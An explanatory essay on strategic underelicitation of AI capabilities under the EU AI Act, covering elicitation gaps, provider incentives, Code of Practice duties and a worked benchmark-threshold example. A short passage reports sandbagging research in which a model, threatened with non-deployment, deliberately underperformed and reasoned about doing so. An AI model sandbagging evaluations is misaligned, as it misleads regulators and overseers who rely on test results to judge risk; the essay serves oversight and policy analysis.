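# Strategic underelicitation of AI capabilities: how weak testing can hide what a model can do, and how regulators can respond

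## Capability, elicitation and the score a regulator sees

Strategic underelicitation means deliberately testing an AI model weakly, so that its reported score is lower than what it can do. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) described it as one of two ways a company might game the tests that decide its legal duties. These duties come from the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, which puts extra obligations on providers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities". A provider is the company that develops a model and places it on the market. Whether a model has such capabilities has to be found out by testing, and whoever runs the test decides how hard to try to elicit them.

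The effort put into elicitation can change a model's score a great deal. In September 2026 ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of machine intelligence, tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses, a harness being the software around the model together with the test environment. In the standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote down, and its best score was 62.7%. The other harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long histories. Astra's best score there was 99.9%, and the runs cost less. With reasoning effort at maximum in both harnesses, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%.

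If a legal duty began at 80% on this test, Astra would be well below the threshold on one score and well above it on the other. ARC Prize publishes both scores because they measure different things. The standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the other harness measures how well a model does with the features its own provider built for it. A regulator has to work out which measurement the statute requires.

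### Performance and capability

Some notation helps. Let m stand for a model and e for a procedure for testing it, which covers the prompts, the tools, the software, the computing power and any further training. P(m, e) is the score that m reaches under e. This is elicited performance, and every published benchmark result is a number of this kind. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, which in these terms means finding a good e. Now let E be the set of procedures that count as feasible. The capability of m, relative to E, is the best score that any of them produces:

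C(m, E) = max P(m, e), taken over all e in E

A procedure's elicitation gap is C(m, E) − P(m, e). A test that leaves a large gap underelicits the model.

Two parts of e come up often. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools, a memory and a loop in which it can act, look at the result and act again. The test-time budget is the limit the tester sets on text, time, steps and attempts.

A threshold is the level at which some consequence follows, such as a legal duty or a safety measure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind staff set one. They define the capability at which serious misuse becomes possible, then map it onto a score on a set of test tasks. The score compared with the threshold is a P(m, e), although the concern is about C(m, E).

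If E contains only the standard harness, Astra's capability is 62.7%. If E also contains the second harness, it is 99.9%, even though the model is the same. Enlarging E can raise the maximum but never lower it.

Taking the maximum is only one way to define capability. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability has already assumed some theory of what capability is. They say most benchmarks tacitly borrow a theory from human exams, in which a score equals true ability plus random error that averages out over repeated sittings. They think this assumption fails for current AI systems because the wording of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding context each push a score in a consistent direction. The equation therefore needs a separate term for each of these effects. Repeating a weak procedure a hundred times makes the score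 more precise, but it doesn't remove the effects that keep the score low.

In their experiments, Jo and Wilson treat ability as an average over natural rewordings of a question. That seems right for predicting how a model will serve an ordinary user. A regulator worried about the best-equipped user has more reason to want the maximum, but the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate the model's ability a little. The regulator can correct for this by rerunning the winning procedure before relying on its score.

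The philosophers Harding and Sharadin ask, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, what people mean when they say that a model can do something. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises their answer as saying that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A badly prompted language model may not be doing anything that counts as trying, and much of elicitation consists of creating conditions in which it does.

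### Why a failure proves less than a success

A model's score under any valid procedure is a lower bound on its capability, so a score of 5% shows only that its capability is at least 5%. To show that a model cannot do something, a tester would have to show that every procedure in E fails, and no tester runs more than a small sample of them. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a formal treatment of how much work a system needs to acquire an ability, contains the same asymmetry. One successful run gives an upper bound on the work required, but a lower bound requires a proof about all successful runs.

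A model's test score can be far below its capability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, recount that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow flaws (a common kind of memory error) in a cybersecurity benchmark. A different team then put the same model in a new scaffold, where it exploited 71% on the first attempt. When allowed several attempts, it exploited all the flaws, twenty times the original share.

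By 2026 it was no longer controversial that tests bound capability only from below. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls this a commonplace and adds that a claim of inability is "only as good as the effort spent asking". Barnett and Thiergart are reluctant to give that effort much weight. They hold that a failed test is not strong evidence of inability, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached its limit. But if skilled people search long and in varied ways and keep failing, that should lower one's estimate of the capability somewhat. How much depends on the quality of the search, which the score does not record. Shah and colleagues have a similar reservation about their own company's testing, since an attacker may put in much more effort than the developer did.

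The lower bound holds only if the test is valid. A model can score well without the ability being tested if it has memorised the answers or if the scaffold solves the task. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, built a system around a very small model, and the system found all nine planted software weaknesses. When they removed the components they had written by hand, the model triggered none of them, so most of the success came from the surrounding software. E should therefore exclude procedures that contain the solution, or the regulator should say openly that it is assessing the whole system.

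### Which procedures count as feasible

Capability has no definite value until someone specifies E, the set of elicitation procedures over which the maximum score is taken. If E contains only the procedure the provider happened to use, capability equals the reported score by definition, and underelicitation is impossible. If E is so wide that it includes retraining the model at any length on any data, a regulator learns very little from the maximum, because at some point retraining teaches the model a new skill.

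A regulator has to assume a level of computing power, time and expertise somewhere between these. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, bases this choice on who might misuse the model. Malicious users differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and access to computing resources, so each group has its own E. Barnett and Thiergart add the harder case of a system acting on its own. For human misuse, a tester need only consider what humans can draw out of a model, but a system acting on its own might use abilities that no human tester had found. Nobody could then specify the relevant E in advance.

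The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives a partial answer. Its appendix on elicitation, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), says signatories must use state-of-the-art methods that minimise underelicitation and match both the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. The code sets this standard for E in words and leaves the budget, in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or hours, to judgement.

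The EU AI Act's own definition of high-impact capabilities is looser still. Recital 111, part of the explanatory preamble, defines them as capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded" in the most advanced general-purpose models. It calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" without naming any, and acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market.

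A definition that compares models can mislead when the models were tested differently, as happened in the coverage of Astra. Many journalists compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the standard harness and the 99.9% from the other one, and admits that the site's own coverage had made the same comparison. Both m and e had changed, so the difference between the scores doesn't isolate the effect of either. The same mismatch becomes a regulatory problem when the recorded scores of the most advanced models come from strong procedures and a provider tests its new model with a weak one, because the new model can then appear to fall short of a standard it meets.

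### Four causes of a low score

A regulator who receives a low score has one number, and quite different histories could lie behind it.

The model may be unable to do the task, in which case P(m, e) is low for every feasible e. A model that knows nothing about a subject can guess about a quarter of the answers correctly on a multiple-choice test with four options, and better prompts or more time to think will not help.

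The tester may also have held the model back by accident. OpenAI gives an example in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize had chosen a plain harness so that all models would face the same conditions. But that harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older material, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model deserved a higher score, so its account calls for some caution, though ARC Prize's later results for Astra point the same way. The elicitation gap was at least 25 percentage points and may have been larger, since nobody has shown that OpenAI's setup is the best feasible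 one.

Readers of a test report often cannot detect such an accident. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited thousands of academic papers that evaluate language models. Of the full texts that tested reasoning models, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. Gringras and Salahshoor write that a capability claim without its elicitation conditions is really a claim about a testing configuration.

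Suppose a developer knows about the two settings and that a legal duty begins at 30%. To stay below that threshold, it tests with the plain harness and reports 13.3%, which is strategic underelicitation. The figure is true, and an honest tester could have got the same result by accident. The two cases differ only in why the developer chose e, which a regulator cannot determine from the score.

In the remaining case, the problem is in the model, even though the testing procedure may be excellent. Someone may have altered the model to hide what it can do. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that developers could train a system to underperform if they benefit from its seeming less capable. This is possible at least in experiments, since *What Lies Beyond Perception* cites work in which researchers fine-tuned models to imitate the capability profile of a weaker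 model.

A model may also deliberately score low without having been trained to. Researchers call this sandbagging, and many also use the word for developers, though it is clearer to keep it for models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics, then told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. The model did worse than it did without the warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Because the researchers supplied both the goal and the threat, the result shows that a model can behave this way under such pressure but gives little evidence of how often one would do so unprompted. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) listed sandbagging as a hypothetical failure, separate from poor elicitation.

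These causes are hard to tell apart. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) listed as an open question how to distinguish a model that lacks a capability from one that has it but did not use it. One possible method comes from forensic psychology, where a person who scores well below chance on a multiple-choice test must know the right answers in order to avoid them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models instructed to underperform. The models drifted towards particular answer positions instead of steering away from the correct answer, so a score near chance does not rule out deliberate failure.

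### The Joint Research Centre study

The study by Hobbhahn and colleagues is one of six that the European Commission (2025) published in October 2025 to inform how it applies the Act. The studies came from a pool of 15 outside experts, which the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, ran from September 2024 to June 2025. The Centre worked closely with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The study does not bind providers, and the editors state that its contents are the authors' opinion and in no way the Commission's position.

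Hobbhahn and colleagues mainly propose a method for identifying high-impact capabilities, which combines scores on several benchmarks and compares the total with that of a reference model. They also briefly discuss two ways a provider could game the result. In strategic underperformance, the provider makes the model itself less competent, on all the benchmarks or on a particular one. In strategic underelicitation, the provider leaves the model unchanged but gets a worse result from it than it could give. They think underelicitation is unlikely on question-and-answer tests, where their proposal fixes the procedure in detail, and easier in agent evaluations, in which a model uses tools to work through a task in many steps.

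The paper leans towards using a common procedure for every model. It aims to measure relative differences between models, not each model's maximum, so it does not ask for the best possible scaffold. A common procedure is cheaper and more even-handed than searching for every model's ceiling. However, it ranks models correctly only if it understates each one's capability by a similar amount, and a harness that discards reasoning will most reduce the scores of models that rely on keeping it.

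A regulator's options also depend on which of the two strategies the provider uses. Against underelicitation, Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that a substantially better result obtained by the authority should replace the provider's own. That can work because the regulator has the same m and needs only a better e. If the provider has changed m, the regulator can test skilfully and still get the low score.

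## When a low score benefits the developer

A provider has a reason to test weakly only if it benefits from a lower score. Under EU law, a low score can save a provider money or help it avoid delay or outside scrutiny at several points, and the benefit varies considerably between them.

### Classification under the AI Act

A provider benefits most if its model stays out of the regulated class. *Article 51*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, places a general-purpose model in the class "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with suitable tools "including indicators and benchmarks". Systemic risk is, roughly, the risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, security or fundamental rights that can spread through the many products built on one model.

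The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) describes the duties that come with membership of the class. Companies that sign the Code write a framework for managing risk, assess each model fully before release and send the AI Office a report on it. They also protect the model's parameters from theft and report serious incidents, some of them within two days. A provider whose model falls outside the class has none of these duties. The changes to the Act that took effect in July 2026 did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes.

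Article 51 gives no benchmark score at which a model enters the class. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer illustrative scores. A provider would begin with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge with ten options per question, and a model scoring below 65% would not be tested further. The next tests would be GPQA-diamond, a set of hard questions that can each take a human expert over half an hour, with a cut-off of 40%, and the most difficult level of the MATH mathematics benchmark, with a cut-off of 45%. Only models that meet these cut-offs would take the expensive agent tests and receive a combined score.

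The staged design spares developers of weak models the expense of unnecessary tests. But it also lets a provider that scores 64% on the first test skip the later ones, which might have contradicted that result. This matters little if the regulator specifies the procedure for the first test, as Hobbhahn and colleagues propose. If the regulator kept the stages but did not specify the procedure, a provider could avoid all the later tests with one weak result.

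They also want the thresholds updated every six months, so that they rise as the most advanced models improve and older models drop out of the class. A provider that gets a new model scored just under a threshold may therefore not need the low score for long, since within a year the model could fall below the threshold even when tested properly. The low score would have given the provider lighter duties in the first months after release, when outsiders know least about what the model can do.

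Some routes into the class don't depend on a capability score. The Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, and the editors of the Joint Research Centre's studies mention a model's reach as one basis for classification. Weak testing doesn't change how many users a model has. A companion study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes a "dual-trigger" framework that adds safety benchmarks to capability triggers. This would make a low capability score less valuable if either trigger were enough for classification, because the provider would have to avoid both. If a regulator required both, a low capability score would still keep the model out of the class.

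### Contesting the presumption from training compute

The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. This presumption doesn't depend on test results, but a low score can help the provider contest it. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, a provider can do so on the basis of the model's capabilities.

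*Article 52* of the EU AI Act gives a provider two weeks to notify the European Commission once its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or once it becomes known that the model will. The provider may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it rejects them and the model remains classified as having systemic risk.

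Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* says the provider's task is to show that the model does not have high-impact capabilities, and test results are the obvious evidence to submit. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that the burden of rebuttal lies with the provider. This helps the regulator, because a provider that submits no tests stays in the systemic-risk class.

But it doesn't settle how much a low score proves. To rebut the presumption on grounds of capability, a provider has to show that C(m, E) is below the level of the most advanced models, and its own test score is only a lower bound on C(m, E). The Commission would need to know how hard the provider searched for a better procedure and what those attempts showed, and the phrase "sufficiently substantiated" seems to let it ask.

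The Commission may have to judge many such arguments. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the compute threshold in the coming months. The threshold dates from 2023, and the Commission had not committed to updating it. Some of these models will presumably be well behind the leading ones, and their providers will have honest grounds for a rebuttal. An underelicited score would then look just like the genuine low scores the Commission receives.

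A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can request a reassessment after six months, but the request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. New low scores from tests that the provider could have run earlier should carry little weight.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Low scores also help providers whose models are already in the class. The Code of Practice lightens several duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model can be one that has been through the Code's full risk assessment or one that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The provider must know the reference model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

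The company makes the comparison separately for each risk, such as help with biological weapons. It must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model must not score higher than the reference model on any relevant "light-weight" benchmark, beyond a negligible margin of error, although the company may disregard a small increase in capability that does not materially raise the risk. The company must also have no reasonable grounds, including any known difference between the models, to believe that the risk has materially increased.

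A model that qualifies saves its provider the following:

- Independent outside evaluators don't have to test it for that risk before release.
- The provider doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to it for that risk after release.
- If it qualifies for every risk the provider has identified, the provider can skip the six-monthly update of its report to the AI Office.
- The provider doesn't have to publish a summary of that report.

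The first two savings matter most for underelicitation because they remove the people most likely to get a higher score. A company that obtains the status by undereliciting a model also avoids the outside evaluators who might have shown that the model did not deserve it. The AI Office still receives the company's report, which must justify the status and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples can reveal broken tools or refusals, but not how the model would have performed with a better scaffold.

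The Code limits abuse by requiring the benchmarks to meet its general standard for evaluations, which includes state-of-the-art elicitation, and by requiring the company to add a safety margin for measurement error. A deliberately weak test would therefore breach the Code. The wording about differences between the models is less strict because it depends on what the company knows or has reasonable grounds to believe, and a company that has never looked for a new ability will have fewer such grounds.

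The Code's security rules contain a larger exemption. None of the rules apply to a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose parameters anyone can download, presumably because a thief gains little by stealing something worse than what is free. The exemption covers encryption, background checks on staff and security reviews, and its threshold rises whenever someone releases a stronger open model. It does not specify a test for comparing capabilities, so a provider that compared its own underelicited score with the open model's best published score could appear to qualify when it does not.

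### Thresholds that companies set themselves

Companies also write thresholds into their own safety frameworks. The Code of Practice now requires its signatories to define "systemic risk tiers" by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, at least one must be above the model's current level, and the framework must describe the protections each tier requires. One example is Google DeepMind's threshold for serious misuse, which is a score on a set of test tasks.

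A company can release a model that scores just below the next tier with the protections it already has, but if the model scores slightly higher, the company may have to build new protections first, restrict access or hold the model back. The same company defines the tier, chooses the test and runs it. A manager who wants to release on time has a reason to prefer a low score, though that doesn't make the result false.

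The Code tries to compensate with a safety margin, which should account for underelicitation among other uncertainties. Suppose the company sets the tier at a score of 60% and, with a margin of 10 points, applies the protections once a model scores 50%. A model whose capability is exactly 60% then triggers the protections only if the elicitation gap is 10 points or less. The gaps between harnesses on ARC Prize's puzzle games were 25 points or more. Gaps on other tests may be much smaller, but the Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, and a company that has never tried a stronger elicitation procedure has no good basis for choosing it.

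### Why developers usually want high scores

Developers usually want their models to score high on benchmarks. Hobbhahn and colleagues think this may discourage underelicitation on its own. Companies typically use these benchmarks to show what their models can do, so customers may think a model with a low score is poor.

There is good evidence that developers work to raise their scores on public benchmarks. Hobbhahn and colleagues observe that most of the best results on MMLU-Pro come from elaborate setups, for example with 32 worked examples in the prompt and the best of eight attempts. People don't make that effort on a test where they want a low score. Similarly, after its low score on ARC Prize's games, OpenAI published an article on how to raise it.

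*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which the developer wants a high score. An evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, and the developer then decides what kind of AI model to build to maximize its published score. If the tasks are fixed and known, the developer concentrates on them and neglects other abilities that society cares about. Choosing tasks at random gives the developer a reason to improve a wider range of abilities.

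Truong and colleagues also point to a growing literature on contamination, in which test questions turn up in a model's training data and raise its score. This literature shows that published scores can be too high, but it is weaker evidence of deliberate inflation, because questions circulate online and can enter training data by accident. They also assume in their model of the developer's incentives that a higher score is always better. But they list "regulatory attention" alongside market position and investment as things that leaderboard performance brings, and a company may well want less regulatory attention.

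It helps to write the trade-off down. Let V(s) be the commercial value to a provider of reporting a score s, and let D be the cost of the duties that begin at a threshold T. Suppose that good testing would give the model a score of h, somewhere above T. Leaving aside penalties and the provider's own scruples, it gains by reporting a score just below T if

D > V(h) − V(T)

The right-hand side is the reputational damage, which depends on how far the score has to fall. With a threshold of 65%, a model that would score 85% in an honest test has to lose 20 points, and customers would probably notice. A model that would score 67% has to lose a little over two, and few customers would care. Reputational concerns therefore deter underelicitation least when a model is only slightly above the threshold, which is also when an honest test could most easily have put it below.

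How much a low score costs the developer also depends on whether customers judge the model by it. Underelicitation doesn't make the product worse, as degrading the model itself would, and customers who try the model can find this out for themselves. The low score may put off some buyers at first, but its effect should fade as customers use the model.

### When customers never see the score

The reputational argument holds only if customers and the regulator see the same score. A provider could advertise the result from its best harness and give the regulator the result from a plain one, and both would be true. If both scores are for the same benchmark, the regulator can use the advertised one to challenge the lower one, but this does not work when the provider has published nothing comparable.

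A low score will often benefit the developer in tests of dangerous capabilities. The Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Few customers choose a model because it gives good advice on pathogens. Cyber offence is a partial exception, because a security firm may pay for a model that finds software flaws, and the developer might then want to advertise that ability. For most of the other risks, V(s) is close to flat or even falls as the score rises, so a modest D is enough to make a low score attractive.

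Much of this testing also stays out of public view. Under the Code, the AI Office receives the full report, while the public gets at most a high-level summary of the results, from which the company may remove sensitive commercial information. The company need not publish even a summary for a "similarly safe or safer" model. Models that a company uses only internally don't need to attract customers, and Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that these may still fall under the Act. The reputational argument therefore works best for the general benchmarks that Hobbhahn and colleagues had in mind. Reputational pressure offers almost no protection when the score on a biological-weapons test goes only to a regulator.

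It is easier to show that developers have an incentive to underelicit than to show that any have done so. Hobbhahn and colleagues present strategic underelicitation as something an adversarial company could attempt, and in discussing it they name no company that has. Even a complete absence of accusations would be only mildly reassuring, because the score alone would not reveal underelicitation and, until recently, no EU authority could compel a comparison. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission's powers to evaluate models itself and to impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million took effect only on 2 August 2026.

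### Deliberate choice and motivated neglect

A company can end up with a conveniently low score without anyone planning it. Imagine a team that has tested a model for a week and found that it fails most tasks. Another month of work on the scaffold would cost salaries and computing time. A higher score might justify that expense on a benchmark used for marketing, but if the test decides whether the release goes ahead, the extra work would probably just delay it. The low score will stand if no manager approves the extra month, even if nobody orders the team to stop.

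The same bias can affect how people check results. A team that gets a surprisingly high score on a test of dangerous capabilities will look for leaked answers or a faulty grader. It may not look for a broken tool when the score is low and suits everyone, even if every check it does carry out is honest. The remaining errors will then mostly be ones that lower the score.

In motivated neglect, nobody knows how large the elicitation gap is because nobody paid to find out, whereas strategic underelicitation involves choosing a procedure known to be weaker. The boundary is blurred, since a manager who refuses to fund the testing because she fears the result has made something very like a deliberate choice. The reported score is equally wrong in both cases, so a regulator has the same reason to replace it, but the difference matters when the regulator decides on blame.

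Weak testing may well be more often the result of neglect than of intent. Neglect requires no conspiracy, leaves no incriminating instructions, and lets everyone involved think well of themselves. This is a guess based on the incentives.

The Code of Practice deals with neglect mainly by regulating resources. Evaluation teams must have enough time, and the Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most risks and methods. They must also have enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and enough engineering support to find the bugs and refusals that lead to "artificially lowered capability estimates". At larger companies, at least one executive who is not responsible for research or products must support and monitor risk management. The company's report to the AI Office must describe the access and resources its internal evaluators received.

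The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the part of the Code that assigns these responsibilities. It gives a detailed checklist for who should be responsible for what. It covers the resources that management must allocate in less depth, though it lists people, money, information and computing power among them. A company could therefore satisfy the checklist and still give its testers too few resources, and the AI Office would have to argue about what "appropriate" resources are.

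A company can have a good reason for a small testing budget. The Code allows "lighter-touch" evaluations while a model is in development, and a quick test of a model far below the threshold saves money and misleads nobody, provided that the company tests harder before the model gets close. A regulator learns more from how the effort changes as scores approach the threshold than from the size of the budget. A company that wants to know whether its model crosses the threshold spends more on elicitation as scores get close. If its budget stays flat or shrinks, the regulator has a reason to run the test itself.

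## A worked example: how weak testing moves a model below a regulatory threshold

Hobbhahn and colleagues tried their scoring method on 33 real models. A regulator can use their figures to calculate how large an elicitation gap must be to move a model below the threshold. They call this trial a mock example and warn that it has many known failures. The worst failure they report is the score of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that they accidentally underelicited.

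### From four scores to one

The full method uses six benchmarks. The example leaves out the two agent tests and keeps MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, the hardest level of MATH, and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Testing 33 models on these gives a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The researchers estimated a few missing entries from the rest.

They then standardise each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. A value of 1 on any benchmark now means that a model is one standard deviation above the average model.

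The next step, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the four columns on which the models differ most. Models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others, so a sum in which all four weights have the same sign spreads strong and weak models far apart. Subtracting programming from mathematics would leave most of them bunched together. The sum with the widest spread is the first principal component, which the researchers interpret as general capability. It accounts for 69% of the variation in their table, and the score leaves out the rest. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that runs and compiles benchmarks, shows the same pattern in a larger collection, where a single dimension gives a good approximation of scores on 39 benchmarks.

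By folding the standardisation into the weights, Hobbhahn and colleagues arrive at a formula that anyone can apply to raw scores. Let a, b, c and d be a model's scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, written as fractions between 0 and 1. The combined score is then

S = 2.60a + 3.27b + 2.30c + 1.98d − 5.25

The four standardised columns have almost equal weight in S, but the models' scores vary less on GPQA-diamond (a spread of about 15 points) than on HumanEval (about 24). One percentage point on GPQA-diamond therefore changes S by two thirds more than one point on HumanEval.

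To set the threshold, the regulator picks a model it considers borderline and uses that model's score. Hobbhahn and colleagues arbitrarily chose OpenAI's GPT-4o. It scored 73.5%, 43.9%, 47.6% and 90.2% on the four benchmarks, so its overall score is 1.91 + 1.44 + 1.09 + 1.79 − 5.25 = 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. Eight of the other models score higher.

### How far a score has to fall

Underelicitation lowers S by the sum of the points lost on each benchmark multiplied by that benchmark's weight. A model falls below the threshold when this sum is larger than its original margin, S − 0.99.

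Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.78, a margin of 0.79. The four weights add up to 10.15, so an equal loss on every benchmark would have to be 0.79 / 10.15, or nearly 8 percentage points. If the whole loss fell on GPQA-diamond, it would have to be 0.79 / 3.27, or 24 points. The same calculation for other models gives the number of points each must lose to reach the line:

| Model | S | Equal loss on all four | Loss on GPQA-diamond alone | Loss on MMLU-Pro alone |
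|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 3.11 | 20.8 | 64.6 | not possible |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.78 | 7.7 | 24.0 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.34 | 3.4 | 10.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.11 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 4.4 |

A 24-point loss would leave Claude with 32% on GPQA-diamond, where guessing gives 25%, and a regulator would probably ask about it. An eight-point loss on every benchmark is much easier to overlook, because honest testers disagree by about that much. Epoch AI notes that Claude's published GPQA-diamond score was 65%, while its own 16 runs averaged 55%, and attributes the difference to test settings. A ten-point change on that benchmark moves S by 0.33, almost the whole margin of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and nearly three times that of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

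Chance can also affect whether a model as close to the threshold as Qwen falls above or below it. GPQA-diamond has only 198 questions, and Qwen's margin on it is seven questions. When Epoch AI ran one open model with different prompts and sampling settings, the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. A shortfall of that size would not show that anyone had underelicited the model on purpose.

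Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version, in which S is roughly the plain average of the four scores. To fall below the threshold, Claude would then have to lose 29 points on any one benchmark, or about 7 points on each of the four. Equal weights remove the extra sensitivity to GPQA-diamond but don't protect against testing that is slightly weak on every benchmark.

The researchers tested how stable their ranking is when they add random noise to the scores or remove benchmarks and models, and concluded that it is robust enough for practical purposes. Their measure, Kendall's tau, compares two rankings by counting the pairs of models that change order. With noise of about 5 points on every score, tau was 0.91, as 23 of the 528 pairs swapped. This is good evidence about random error, but underelicitation lowers one model's scores. If Claude fell to just below the threshold, it would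 change places with only three models and tau would be 0.99. The ranking would look more stable than in the mildest noise test, where tau was 0.97, even though a model had left the regulated class.

The threshold also depends on elicitation, because it is set by GPT-4o's scores. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced R1, lists GPT-4o at 49.9% on GPQA-diamond, six points above the figure in the European example, and at 72.6% on MMLU-Pro, about one point below the example's figure. Using those two scores raises the threshold to 1.17, which puts Qwen below it even though nobody has retested Qwen. The two teams may have used different versions of GPT-4o, but a regulator still has to elicit the reference model as carefully as the models it is compared with, because a weak test of the reference model lowers the threshold and can bring models into the class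 that don't belong there.

### What the screening steps change

The first cut-off in the tiered procedure, 65% on MMLU-Pro, removes 19 of the 33 models in the example after one cheap test that most providers run anyway. All nine models at or above the GPT-4o line pass this cut-off and the later ones. If the scores are sound, screening saves a lot of work without missing any of those nine.

The tiered procedure is much more sensitive to a weak score than the formula alone. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 68.4% on MMLU-Pro. If slightly worse testing had lowered that score by 3.5 points, S would have dropped from 1.34 to 1.25 under the formula alone, still well above the threshold. The model would have to lose 13 points on that benchmark to fall below it. Under the tiered procedure, a loss of 3.5 points is enough to end the assessment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have to lose just over 12 points on MMLU-Pro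 under the tiered procedure, compared with 30 under the formula alone.

The reason is that the formula lets a strong result make up for a weak one. A model with perfect scores on the other three benchmarks would be above the line even if it scored zero on MMLU-Pro. No real model has such uneven scores, so the screen uses the MMLU-Pro score as a guide to the other three, but underelicitation on that test makes the score an unreliable guide.

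The error can also affect other assessments. The companion study on safety benchmarks, edited by Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), recommends reserving the more rigorous and costly safety evaluations for models that meet a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk uses. Under such a scheme, one poor result on a multiple-choice test could exempt a model from those evaluations.

A regulator could still avoid most of the testing that the screen saves by treating scores just under the cut-off as undecided. Four models in the example scored between 60% and 65% on MMLU-Pro. Sending them on to the next tests would raise the number of models that continue from 14 to 18, and would protect against score losses of up to five points. Protecting against larger losses would require testing more models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 49.9%, and a margin wide enough to include it would have readmitted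 ten of the 19 models the screen removed.

### The DeepSeek-R1 case

R1 scored −2.66, third from the bottom of the 33 models. DeepSeek had released it in January 2025 as a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Hobbhahn and colleagues report that in the European example, R1 constantly ran out of tokens before it submitted an answer, and they call their elicitation of the model "broken".

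The resulting scores were far below the published ones. On MMLU-Pro the model scored 49.9% in the example, while Guo and colleagues report 84.0%. On GPQA-diamond it scored 7.1%, against their 71.5%. Guo and colleagues used a MATH sample of mixed difficulty, so the better comparison is Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025)*, which lists the January model at 93% on the hardest level, against 26.5% in the example. Epoch AI also lists it at 69% on GPQA-diamond, so DeepSeek's own figure of 71.5% was probably not much inflated.

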